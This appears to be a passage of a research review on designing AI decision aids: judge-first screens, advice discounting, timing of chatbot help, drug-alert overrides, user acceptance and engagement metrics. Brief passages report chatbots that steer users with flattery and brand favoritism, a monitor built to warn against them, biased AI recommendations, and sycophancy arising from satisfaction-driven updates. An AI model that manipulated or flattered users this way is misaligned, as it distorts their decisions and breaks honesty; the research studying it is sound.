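Finally, a student takes a course to learn, while the user of a decision aid may only want to finish the case. Attempting each case first may be worth the extra time for a trainee who will later work alone. Someone who will always have the aid gains much less from learning to work without it, and may reasonably object to training she didn't ask for. She can also avoid the effort by clicking the most likely answer without thinking and waiting for the AI's, and there is little reason to expect her to learn from that.

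## Whether judging first improves decisions made with AI

If a user will always have the aid, judging first is worthwhile only if it makes her decisions with the AI more accurate. The 2021 meal experiment did not settle whether it does, because making users think helped when the AI was wrong but did not clearly raise overall accuracy.

Judging first could improve decisions or make them worse because of *anchoring*, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they consider. A user who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it and miss its mistakes, but a user who answers first may anchor on her own answer and reject good advice.

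### How people weigh advice against their own answers

Research on human advisers supports the second worry. Much of it uses the judge-advisor system, which, as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes it, has the same steps as a judge-first screen. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) used it to ask about the dates of historical events and found that people gave more weight to their own estimates than to the adviser's, which psychologists call *egocentric discounting*. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people typically move only about a third of the way toward the advice, even though averaging the two answers would be more accurate.

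How much this reduces accuracy depends on how good the adviser is. The table gives typical errors for an invented task, assuming that the person's and the adviser's errors are unrelated and unbiased.

| | Adviser as accurate as the person | Adviser twice as accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Person's own estimate | 10 | 10 |
| Adviser's estimate | 10 | 5 |
| Person moves a third of the way | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Best possible mix of the two | 7.1 | 4.5 |

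People lose almost no accuracy by giving too little weight to advice from an equally good adviser, but when the adviser is twice as accurate as they are, they would do better to copy its advice. Discounting advice was probably fairly harmless when it came from colleagues, but it substantially reduces accuracy when the adviser is a much better AI.

The veterinary radiologists who judged first also rarely changed their minds, switching in only about 5% of the cases where their first answer differed from the AI's. When two yes-or-no answers differ, exactly one is right. Since the AI was right on 94% of findings and these radiologists on about 90%, the AI must have been right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements. Unless the radiologists could tell when the AI was right, they would have made more correct decisions by switching every time, although this comparison treats a missed disease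 and a false alarm as equally bad.

A person's first judgment also affects what she thinks of the AI's advice. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and were more willing to accept them, when the recommendations matched their own judgment. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites similar findings, including one that people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI. But it also cites a study in which clinicians moved toward an algorithm's estimates even when they had strongly disagreed at first.

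Most of this research can't show that judging first causes people to discount advice, because every participant judged first. They might have given the advice just as little weight if they had seen it at the start. The radiologists who saw the AI's findings from the start were right only 91% of the time, so they must have rejected a lot of good advice too.

Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) varied the order in *Pushing away from representative advice*. Across five studies, people who saw the advice before forming an opinion gave fewer estimates close to it than people who judged first and then revised. Those who saw the advice first were also more likely to view it unfavorably and look for further information. Both kinds of anchoring predict the opposite.

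The result may not carry over to most screens that show AI advice. People in these studies gave numerical estimates, and someone who thinks a number is roughly right can still adjust it a little. On a yes-or-no question, people can only accept the advice or reject it. But the studies are a good reason not to assume that people will move toward whatever they see first.

### Experiments that changed when the AI's advice appeared

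Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, compared several ways of showing people an algorithm's risk estimates. Online participants predicted outcomes for criminal defendants awaiting trial and for loan applicants. In one version, they made a prediction, saw the algorithm's estimate and could then revise. Participants did comparatively well in this judge-first version but were still less accurate than the algorithm alone.

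In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, by contrast, radiologists who judged first were slightly less accurate overall, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

Cabitza and colleagues (2023) reached a firmer conclusion from two studies in *Rams, hounds and white boxes*. In one, 12 radiologists evaluated 240 knee scans. In the other, 44 people with varying expertise read 20 electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. AI-first procedures were associated with higher diagnostic accuracy than judge-first procedures, people alone or the AI alone.

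Other ways of making people think have sometimes raised total accuracy. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites an experiment by Li and colleagues on predicting diabetes. They found that combining AI explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made decisions more accurate. Guided reflection gives the user something specific to think about, unlike a plain judge-first screen, which only collects an answer.

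The quality of the AI may explain part of the disagreement. Nobody can predict very accurately whether a particular defendant will miss a court date, so an algorithm that predicts this will make many mistakes, and users who judge first have more chances to gain from ignoring it. A good image classifier makes far fewer mistakes. The users also differed, since Green and Chen's participants had no special training. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment has varied both the AI's accuracy and the users' expertise while changing the order of the advice.

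### Ten minutes or thirty

Judging first takes time, which people in a hurry may not be able to use well. Swaroop and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles, with and without time pressure, and varied whether they saw the AI's recommendation before or after making their own decision. Time pressure changed which kinds of AI help worked best. People who tended to overrely on the AI also used the help differently from those who didn't, so the best order may depend on the user as well as the time pressure.

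Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested timing with a longer task. Each of their 393 US participants played a city council member. A company had contaminated the local water and was offering to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, including a map of the contamination, a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs and an irrelevant birthday interview with the company's founder. They had to decide whether to accept the offer and write an essay explaining why.

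The researchers randomly gave people either 10 or 30 minutes. In an earlier pilot, people with no time limit had taken about 20 minutes. The researchers also varied access to a chatbot based on GPT-4o and loaded with all the documents. One group had it for the first third of the time, another had it throughout, a third had it only for the last third, and a fourth had no chatbot.

Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on whether a source was trustworthy. They lost points for invented facts, repetition and writing errors. A language model graded the essays, and one of the researchers checked its grading by scoring 100 participants' essays by hand. After writing their essays, participants summarized as many of the seven documents as they could remember.

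| Average score | AI at the start | AI throughout | AI at the end | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Documents recalled, 10 minutes | 1.96 | 1.85 | 1.94 | 2.11 |
| Documents recalled, 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when given 10 minutes and the worst when given 30. The abstract states that early access "impaired" performance when people had enough time, but no two groups differed significantly at 30 minutes. At 10 minutes, both groups with early access did significantly better than the group that got the chatbot at the end, but not significantly better than people with no chatbot.

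The overall pattern is stronger evidence than the separate comparisons. The effect of access depended significantly on the time limit. At 30 minutes, the two groups that started alone scored about 1.2 points higher on average than the two that started with the chatbot, with a standard error of roughly 0.4, calculated from the published standard errors. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, though it may look more convincing than it should if the grouping was chosen after the results were known.

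The comparison more relevant to a designer deciding when to offer help is between the group that had the chatbot throughout and the group that got it at the end. At 30 minutes, they differed by 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 0.6, which is only suggestive.

The chatbot also didn't raise the essay scores of people who used it at the end of the 30 minutes. They scored practically the same as people without it, so starting alone seems only to have avoided a loss. The chatbot did make the essays less one-sided. The gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer averaged 3.4 for people who got the chatbot at the end and 4.4 for people without it, a significant difference. Some people still took in the other side after working alone for 20 minutes. Eight who had written only arguments against the offer added about two each in its favor, all of which had also appeared in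 the chatbot's replies.

Extra time helped people much less if they had the chatbot from the start. Tripling the time raised essay scores by 0.7 points for people who had the chatbot only at the start and by 1.2 for those who had it throughout, compared with 3 to 4 points for people who started alone. People with the chatbot throughout consulted 2.4 documents on average while writing, compared with 3.6 for people without it. They had seen more valid arguments in the chatbot's replies than anyone else, but hardly used the extra time to find more of their own.

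In the same table, people who had the chatbot from the start scored two-thirds as high as the best group after 10 minutes of work, a third of the time that group took. Someone who has many routine decisions to make and wants to save effort might reasonably settle for that.

Participants also assessed their own critical thinking, and their answers were nearly the same regardless of when they had the chatbot. A designer relying on those answers would have missed the reversal. But the questions were only about how well people had thought, so the answers don't show whether people minded waiting for help.

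The experiment also can't show whether starting alone reduces overreliance. The decision had no correct answer, and the researchers found no case in testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document. People who got the chatbot at the end of 10 minutes had only about three minutes with it, and 38% of them said they used it little or not at all.

Zhi and colleagues suggest that AI tools could ask users how much time they have and adjust the help to fit. That is consistent with their results, but they did not test such a tool.

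### Biased and manipulative advice

Making people think reduces overreliance only if thinking helps them notice that the advice is wrong. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, report a case where it did not. Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing designs with 373 people who made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies, using recommendations from a biased AI. None reduced the AI's effect on bias in people's decisions. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition, the group for whom Buçinca and colleagues suggested stricter forcing.

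One possible explanation is that nobody can see this kind of bias in a single case. If an AI recommends calling the police slightly too often for one group of patients, each recommendation may look reasonable. In the meal experiment, a careful user could catch a mistake by looking at the photograph, but a user who sees a single recommendation can't check whether it would have been different for a patient from another group.

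Changing how the AI words its advice may work better. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased. The flags required no extra step, but they may have worked by reducing the AI's influence in general, which would make good advice less effective too.

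Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied a different problem, chatbots that steer people with flattery, favoritism toward a brand and other tricks. They built software that monitors a conversation and warns the user when it detects a trick. In their experiment, 150 participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used such tricks at set points. Participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without warnings, 53.7% when warned at the time, and 63.0% when they also had to write a response to the warning.

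So the extra effort gave no detectable benefit. The difference between the two kinds of warning was not significant, and with only 30 people in each group, the experiment can't establish that writing a response made things worse. It also measured only how often people followed manipulative recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the warnings made people less likely to follow good ones.

### Cognitive forcing in medicine

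Designers of AI screens borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, but the original idea relied on doctors to check themselves. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), emergency physician Pat Croskerry proposed that doctors learn where their thinking tends to go wrong and follow a rule that counters the mistake. For example, a doctor who finds one fracture on an X-ray may stop looking, so she should make a habit of searching for a second.

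Croskerry's rules make a doctor question her first impression, while a judge-first screen makes her commit to it. If she then treats the recorded answer as a position to defend, the screen could strengthen the habit he was trying to break. An AI that disagrees with her can make her consider an alternative, as Croskerry's rules do, but only if she takes the disagreement seriously. Evidence that the medical strategies work would therefore give little reason to expect that judge-first screens do too.

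The medical evidence is not encouraging. *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino and colleagues, 2014) describes a controlled trial with medical students on an emergency medicine rotation. Some received training in forcing strategies, and all then diagnosed test cases designed to bring out the biases that the training covered. The trained students did not make significantly fewer errors.

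That trial is a fair test of teaching people to force themselves to think. A student has to notice that she is in a risky situation, remember the rule and apply it, and she may fail at any of these. Software can enforce the rule, so it might work where training failed. The students were also beginners, who may not have known enough to find the right diagnosis even when they looked again.

### Why forcing on every case costs more as AI improves

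As the accuracy rule implies, judging first becomes harder to justify as AI improves. There is also a limit to how much any design can help. Let $L$ be the accuracy that judging first costs when the AI is right. Even if the design let users catch every one of the AI's mistakes, and AI-first users caught none, the gain on those cases could not exceed 100 percentage points. Judging first can then raise total accuracy only if the AI's accuracy $p$ satisfies

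$$p < \frac{1}{1+L}$$

If judging first lowers users' accuracy by 5 points when the AI is right, it lowers total accuracy once the AI is more than about 95% accurate, even if users catch every AI error. If the drop is 2 points, the limit is about 98%. Real designs fall far short of catching every error, so their limit is much lower.

The loss might shrink as AI improves, because users may learn that a very accurate AI is usually worth following. The possible gain might also grow, because people who see the AI's answer first may stop checking it if mistakes become rare, and a forcing design could then recover more. But *Who Does What?* cites research suggesting that forcing can even increase deference to automated advice, and mentions doctors' fatigue with constant alerts.

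The limit also weights all mistakes equally. If missing a tumor is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a hospital could accept a small loss in total accuracy to catch more of the tumors that the AI missed. It would need to know that radiologists who judge first catch more of those tumors, not just that they disagree with the AI more often.

None of this is evidence against asking people to judge first only in doubtful cases, where the AI may often be wrong even if it is excellent overall.

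### A trial that could settle the dispute

To find out whether designers should use judge-first screens today, researchers would have to test them with current models, the mistakes those models make, and experts doing their usual work. Each experiment so far lacks at least one of these. Zhi and colleagues used GPT-4o, Buçinca and colleagues used a simulated AI that was wrong in a quarter of cases, and the radiology study used a real diagnostic tool but included only 19 radiologists.

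Researchers plant errors partly because a trial with realistic error rates needs many more cases. Suppose judging first raises accuracy on the AI's mistakes from 50% to 60%. Researchers would need about 385 of those mistakes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If they arrange for the AI to be wrong 25% of the time, that takes about 1,540 cases per group. If it is wrong 5% of the time, it takes about 7,700, and more if some users are consistently better than others.

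But planting errors changes the behavior that researchers want to measure. A user who catches the AI in a mistake every few cases has good reason to start checking it, while one who sees a mistake once a month may not. Researchers therefore can't simply recalculate the results of a trial with many planted errors for an accurate AI.

A hospital network that reads thousands of scans a week could reach the larger number without planting anything. It could randomly assign each radiologist to a different screen every few weeks and compare their answers with later biopsy results or the verdict of an expert panel that hadn't seen the AI's advice. Researchers would report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong, along with the number of serious misses, the time per case and the radiologists' ratings.

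The trial should include a group that no experiment described here has had, whose members study each scan for as long as judge-first users do but don't record an answer before seeing the AI's advice. They would also see the scan before the AI could influence them, but would have no recorded answer to defend. If they caught as many of the AI's mistakes as judge-first users and accepted more of its good advice, designers should delay the advice and stop asking for a first judgment. If judge-first users caught more mistakes, that would suggest committing to an answer makes people look harder, and designers would have to weigh that benefit against the good advice judge-first users reject.

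## Whether people go on using aids they dislike

A hospital can assign radiologists to a judge-first screen for a trial, but many people who use decision aids can ignore them or switch to something else. If people abandon aids they dislike, even designers who want only accuracy have a practical reason to care about ratings. The case for judging aids by measured results is stronger if the dislike fades or people keep using the aid anyway.

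Suppose an aid raises accuracy by 4 percentage points when people use it, but they use it in only 40% of cases. Overall accuracy then rises by 0.40 × 4, or 1.6 points. A more pleasant aid that people use every time raises overall accuracy more, even if it adds only 2 points. The less pleasant aid does better only if people use it in more than half of cases.

This assumes that the aid helps equally in every case. If all its benefit comes from the hardest 40% of cases, where it adds 10 points, people who use it only on those cases still gain the full 4 points. People who skip it on hard cases because they are in a hurry could gain almost nothing. A designer therefore needs to know which cases people use the aid for, as well as how many.

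### How well ratings predict use

The best-known account of why people use software is the *technology acceptance model* of Fred Davis, who later worked on the what-if experiments. *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) measured two beliefs with six questions each. *Perceived usefulness* is how much a person thinks a system would improve her work, and *perceived ease of use* is how little effort she thinks it would take to use. The table shows how strongly each belief correlated with use.

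| | Use people reported | Future use people predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Perceived ease of use | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Usefulness was the better predictor both times. Davis also suggested that ease may matter mostly because it makes a system seem more useful.

These correlations are high partly because everything in the table is self-reported. Someone who has just called a system useful is likely to predict that she will use it. *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw, 1989) asked 107 people about their intentions to use a system after a one-hour introduction, and those intentions had a correlation of only 0.35 with use 14 weeks later. At that level, if two people were compared, the one with the stronger intention would be the heavier user about 61% of the time. Intentions measured at the end of the 14 weeks had a correlation of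 0.63 with use.

Ease of use had a small effect on intentions to use the tool, and that effect faded over the 14 weeks. At the end, usefulness explained more than half of the variation in intentions. This is encouraging for people who would judge aids by measured results, because it suggests that users can tolerate an awkward screen if they think the tool helps them.

But users have to believe that the aid helps. The planners who used what-if analysis thought it helped when it didn't, and users of a judge-first screen may think it doesn't help when it does, since they rarely see the errors it prevents. The veterinary radiologists who judged first rated the AI as less useful, which by Davis's model is a worse sign for continued use than the complaints about complexity in the meal experiment.

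Evidence from recorded use is harder to find. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* tested the model on an email system with an objective measure of use instead of self-reports. *A review on objective measurement of usage in technology acceptance studies* found that such measures are uncommon, and that the studies using them almost always neglect changes over time.

### Advisor, Coach or Delegate

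Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, compared the AI help people preferred with the help they used and how well they did with it. Their 243 participants played a trading game in groups of three. The chips they traded were worth different amounts to different players, so a good trade could benefit both sides, and players earned a bonus based on their gains. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model:

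- The *Advisor* recommended a move, which the player could accept or change.
- The *Coach* commented on a move the player had already drafted. This is a judge-first design, similar to the optional study modes in some chatbots.
- The *Delegate* made the move, and the player could not change it.

Players could also ignore the AI on any turn. The last row of the table compares the groups' gains with those from an earlier experiment without AI, in which groups achieved 53.7% of the largest possible gain.

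| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Players who used it for at least one proposal | 72% | 62% | 65% |
| Proposals made with it | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Change in group gains, in percentage points | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |

The other 21% of players would choose no AI. The most popular kind of help produced the smallest gain, and fewer than one player in five would choose the kind that produced the largest gain.

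The evidence on preferences is stronger than the evidence on gains. The abstract describes the Delegate's gain as significant, but it was not significant after the researchers corrected for three comparisons (p = 0.10). It's also unclear whether delegation caused the gain. Accepted trades that began with the AI's help were worth about as much in Advisor games as in Delegate games (3.20 and 3.29). Trades that players proposed without AI differed more (2.68 in Advisor games and 3.11 in Delegate games). Zhu and colleagues suggest the Delegate's offers improved everyone's trading, but they acknowledge that better bargainers may have chosen to play Delegate games by hand.

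The two aids also differed less in use than in popularity. Nearly three times as many players preferred the Advisor as preferred the Coach, but players used the Advisor for only about a quarter more of their proposals. People will apparently use an aid a fair amount even if they wouldn't choose it. However, players in a Coach game couldn't switch to the Advisor. In ordinary software, where an easier aid may be one click away, the same dislike could reduce use much more.

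People who used the Coach also often didn't act on its feedback. Only 30.5% changed their offer after receiving it, and when deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, users kept their first answer 96% of the time. The radiologists who judged first were about as reluctant to change their minds.

Most people may have wanted both a ready answer and the right to change it, which only the Advisor offered. Many of those who preferred the Advisor mentioned control, but control can't be the whole explanation, because the Coach left players just as much and was no more popular than the Delegate. The Coach made players draft a move and then wait for an AI that took over 10 seconds to respond, with a limit of 60 seconds for each proposal. But dislike of effort can't explain why so few people chose the Delegate, which required the least.

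### Algorithms that people can adjust

People may accept an aid much more readily if they have even a little control over it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how 20 high school students had ranked on a math test, using nine facts about each student. Participants earned more for better predictions and could use a statistical model's forecasts, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

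When participants had to choose between the model's exact forecasts and their own, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. Another group could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, and 73% of them chose the model.

The researchers then tested smaller adjustments with 816 people online. When the model's forecasts were fixed, 47% of participants chose to use it, compared with 71% when they could change each forecast by up to 10 or 5 percentiles and 68% when they could change it by only 2. Those in the last group who chose the model adjusted its forecasts by 1.3 percentiles on average, less than the limit. In both experiments, people who could adjust the forecasts made more accurate predictions overall, because more of them used the model.

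Effort doesn't seem to explain these choices. Participants who chose the fixed model still had to enter their own forecasts, even though these didn't count, so choosing it saved them no work.

These results support the view that better design can make an aid both effective and liked, since giving users a little more control greatly increased use. They are less relevant to judge-first screens, which already leave the final decision to the user. If people dislike those screens because of the extra step, more control won't change that.

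In earlier work, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it do better than a person. Their third experiment with the math forecasts tested whether giving people some control over the forecasts also reduces this avoidance. They assigned 818 people a way of using the model for 10 forecasts, told them how they had done, and let them choose a method for 10 more. Those who had been free to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied and more likely to choose the model again.

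### Drug alerts that doctors override

Prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as two drugs that interact badly, and many doctors find it annoying. Hospitals can force doctors to see these alerts, but doctors can override them and often do. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, cites a study in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%.

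A high override rate can also reflect good judgment. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that the doctor may already know about the problem or have a good reason to make an exception. At one medical center described in the review of shared decision support, doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check found that 92% of them were clinically insignificant. A doctor who followed only the significant alerts, about four per admission, would have had an override rate of 92%.

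That center redesigned its system to produce 75% fewer alerts, and doctors accepted it better. If the new system kept all the important alerts, about a third of its alerts were important, up from one in twelve. Showing fewer, better alerts follows the same idea as asking users to judge first only in doubtful cases.

It is also uncertain how much these alerts help. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites research linking decision support to up to 81% fewer medication errors in hospitals. But *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, which covers studies through 2024, calls the effect of drug-interaction software on patients unproven. Doctors who override most alerts may be rejecting an aid that doesn't work very well, so the override rates are poor evidence of how people treat an effective aid they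 dislike.

People often blame overrides on *alert fatigue*, in which doctors stop paying attention to warnings after seeing too many irrelevant ones. Ray and Wilson (2026) note that researchers have no clear criteria for identifying it. One sign would be an override rate that rises over time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* provides five years of data on alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers.

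| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 232 | 413 | 513 | 591 | 612 |
| Overridden | 40% | 36% | 34% | 38% | 40% |

The rate at which doctors followed the alerts didn't change significantly, even though the number of alerts more than doubled. Doctors showed no clear sign of tiring of the alerts or coming to accept them. But these are yearly averages, so individual doctors could still have changed. For example, new doctors who followed the alerts could have replaced others who had stopped following them.

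Doctors were also selective about which of these alerts they overrode. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken this kind of painkiller before and, by subtraction, only 4% when the patient had not. They may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug safely could take it again, but the counts don't show whether they were right. They also overrode 30% of alerts for patients whose genes slowed the drug's breakdown the most, compared with 39% for the rest.

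### Does the dislike wear off?

A talk that prepares students for the effort, like the one at Harvard, may reduce their dislike of active learning. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* tested whether running group activities well could also help. The researchers surveyed 4,257 students in 25 science and math classes during the last two weeks of term. Those in active classes were 9.5 percentage points less likely to feel they had learned a great deal, despite similar grades.

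Students in the active classes rated their instructors slightly higher, by 0.15 standard deviations, for running group activities. The researchers estimate that the gap would have been about 12 points without this advantage, so good facilitation seems to offset only a small part of the gap. If the relationship is causal, the advantage would have to be about five times as large to close the gap, according to a rough calculation from the published estimates. Instructors may also struggle to know when they need to improve, because their ratings of their own facilitation were essentially uncorrelated with their students' ratings.

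The survey shows that the difference remained after most of a term in active classes. It can't show whether the difference was larger at the start, because students answered only once.

Much of the evidence on demanding AI aids covers even less time. Participants in the 2021 meal experiment used each screen for 13 questions, and players in Zhu and colleagues' study finished all three games in about an hour. Over the rounds of a game, players' use of the AI to make proposals stayed fairly steady, but their use of it to answer offers fell with all three kinds of help, including the Delegate. Such short sessions can't show what people would do after months of use.

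In the *Communications of the ACM* article on AI suggestions, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva claims that in consumer products and routine decisions, users "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands," however much those demands improve their decisions. He offers no data on use, so this is an opinion. The closest evidence in the article is Louise David and colleagues' analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort. But people often keep doing things they would prefer to avoid, especially at work.

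Riva may still be right about consumer products, since none of the evidence here comes from an app that people are free to delete. He also expects professionals making important decisions to be more willing to accept friction, but the override rates for drug alerts are a reason not to assume this.

### Field trials that record use for months

To find out whether people stop using aids they dislike, researchers would have to track how people use an aid over months of ordinary work. A company could randomly assign employees to one of three screens: one that shows the AI's answer first, one that asks for the employee's own answer first but lets them turn that step off, and one that always asks for their answer first. The software would record how often the second group turned the step off, and on which cases. It would also record how long people in the second and third groups spent on their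 own answers, since someone forced to answer may click anything. The researchers would score everyone's decisions and ask for ratings after a week, a month and six months.

The trial should count every case assigned to each group, even those where people turned the step off. Otherwise, the results would show the judge-first screen's effect only on people who like it enough to keep using it. Ratings should also include the people who quit. Suppose half of the users rate a screen 4 out of 5 and half rate it 2, for an average of 3. If half of the unhappy users quit, the average among those who remain rises to 3.3, although nobody has changed their rating.

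Which aid looks better could depend on the length of the trial. Suppose a demanding aid adds 4 points to accuracy when used, and another adds 2. Everyone uses their assigned aid at first, but use of the demanding one falls by 10% each month while use of the other stays constant. Across all cases, the demanding aid adds an average of 2.4 points over the first year, more than the other aid, but only 1.5 over two years. If its use instead leveled off at 60%, it would stay ahead permanently, and its designers could reasonably accept the complaints.

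## What satisfaction and engagement metrics select for in AI products

Even if users would put up with a demanding aid for years, its maker may drop it much sooner. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it released five major updates to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in about a year. It decides whether to release an update partly by how a small group of users reacts. If those reactions carry enough weight, a company could remove useful friction one small change at a time without deciding that friction was bad.

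### How a change gets into a product

Suppose a designer wants a homework chatbot to ask "What have you tried so far?" before it helps. After engineers build the new version and run automated checks, the company runs an *A/B test*, in which randomly chosen users get the new version, others keep the old one, and analysts compare the two groups on some metric. The company ships the change to everyone if the metric goes up, but if it goes down, the designer usually has to revise or drop the idea.

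OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among its A/B metrics. Other common choices are return visits and time spent.

The question annoys some students on the first day of the A/B test. Any benefit comes later, perhaps in an exam the company knows nothing about. If 100,000 people rate each version and about 80% give a thumbs-up, a difference of 0.4 percentage points exceeds two standard errors. The company can therefore be confident that students like the question slightly less, but it has no data on whether they learn more.

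A product that helps its users can look worse when measured by return visits. A student who asks for help with ten algebra problems a month, then learns to do half of them alone, will send five requests instead of ten. Return visits may instead rise if students become less willing to persist alone, as people did after AI help in one of the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

All six of Chen and Gero's frictions made people take longer, so a company that treated longer sessions as a sign of success might keep a delay even if users learned nothing from it.

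### What ten shipped changes do to accuracy

A hypothetical example shows how much selection by satisfaction could matter. A company tests many small changes, each affecting both satisfaction and accuracy. The two effects are normally distributed with an average of zero and have a correlation of $r$ across changes. The company ships only the half of the changes that raise satisfaction.

The top half of a standard normal distribution has an average of about 0.8, so the expected effect of a shipped change on accuracy is

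$$r\,\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.8\,r\,\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the effects on accuracy. If $\sigma$ is one percentage point and $r$ is −0.3, each shipped change lowers accuracy by 0.24 points on average, and ten lower it by 2.4. If $r$ is +0.3, ten shipped changes raise accuracy by 2.4 points. The table compares this rule with two others when the company tests 20 changes and measures both effects perfectly.

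| The company ships a change if | Changes shipped | Total accuracy change, r = −0.3 | Total accuracy change, r = +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rises | 10 | −2.4 | +2.4 |
| Satisfaction and accuracy both rise | 4 or 6 | +2.8 | +5.2 |
| Accuracy rises | 10 | +8.0 | +8.0 |

The argument against satisfaction metrics therefore depends on the sign of $r$. If $r$ is positive, a company that looks only at satisfaction will improve accuracy without trying to, though more slowly than it could. Even if $r$ is −0.3, ten shipped changes would together raise accuracy by chance about one time in five.

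Hornbæk and Law found weak positive correlations between people's satisfaction and effectiveness in usability studies. These correlations don't settle the question, because $r$ is measured across proposed changes to one product. A company could estimate $r$ by scoring the accuracy of both versions in its old A/B tests.

The correlation probably also varies with the kind of change. Fixing a bug should raise both satisfaction and accuracy, while removing a useful question may raise satisfaction and lower accuracy. If $r$ is +0.3 for fixes and −0.3 for changes in how much work users have to do, and eight of the ten shipped changes are fixes, accuracy rises by about 1.4 points in total. The product therefore looks better every year, even though the other two changes lowered accuracy by half a point.

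### When impulses and considered preferences differ

Engagement can mislead even a company that only wants to make its users happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host could refill the bowl because the guest evidently loves chips, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

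Their model of a media feed gives each user two sets of preferences. Her impulsive side reacts only to the item in front of her. With probability $p$, the item tempts her and she goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise her considered side decides whether to stay. It gets an average value of $v$ from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability $q$ that it still wants more. Every item also costs her $W$, the value of what she could have done instead. The expected session length and the expected value to her considered side are

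$$\text{length}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad \text{value}=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the items she wanted to see, and the second covers those she kept looking at after she had had enough. Her considered side also decides whether to open the app, and she stays away if the expected value is negative.

In the table, $v$ is 1.5 and $W$ is 1. These numbers are illustrative.

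| | q | p | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds her considered interest longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More tempting | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| As tempting as she will tolerate | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| More tempting still | 0.90 | Above 0.83 | 0 | 0 |

She stays for 14 items on two of these feeds, but one is worth seven times as much to her as the other. A company that looked only at session length couldn't tell the two feeds apart. If it kept making the feed more tempting, her sessions would get steadily longer until she suddenly quit.

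In this model, more engagement can benefit the user even when it comes from temptation. If more tempting items are also more valuable, so that $v$ rises by the same amount as $p$, the value to the user nearly doubles, from 5 to 9.7, as sessions lengthen from 10 items to about 12. She loses all of it as they lengthen further to about 24. Kleinberg and colleagues also argue that the effect of features such as autoplay and enforced breaks depends on the content. A break may help someone stop consuming content that is tempting but has little value, but it only gets in the way when the content is worthwhile.

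In the model, a user's real preferences are those of her considered side. This assumption is easier to accept in the case of someone who regrets an evening of scrolling than in the case of someone who finds a chatbot's questions tiresome, because the second person may have thought about it and decided that she would rather have the answer.

The model also suggests that return visits are a better metric than time spent, because users decide deliberately whether to come back. A return visit still shows only that the user expects some benefit, not how much. The model assumes that users can estimate that benefit correctly, which they can't do when an assistant gives bad advice that feels helpful.

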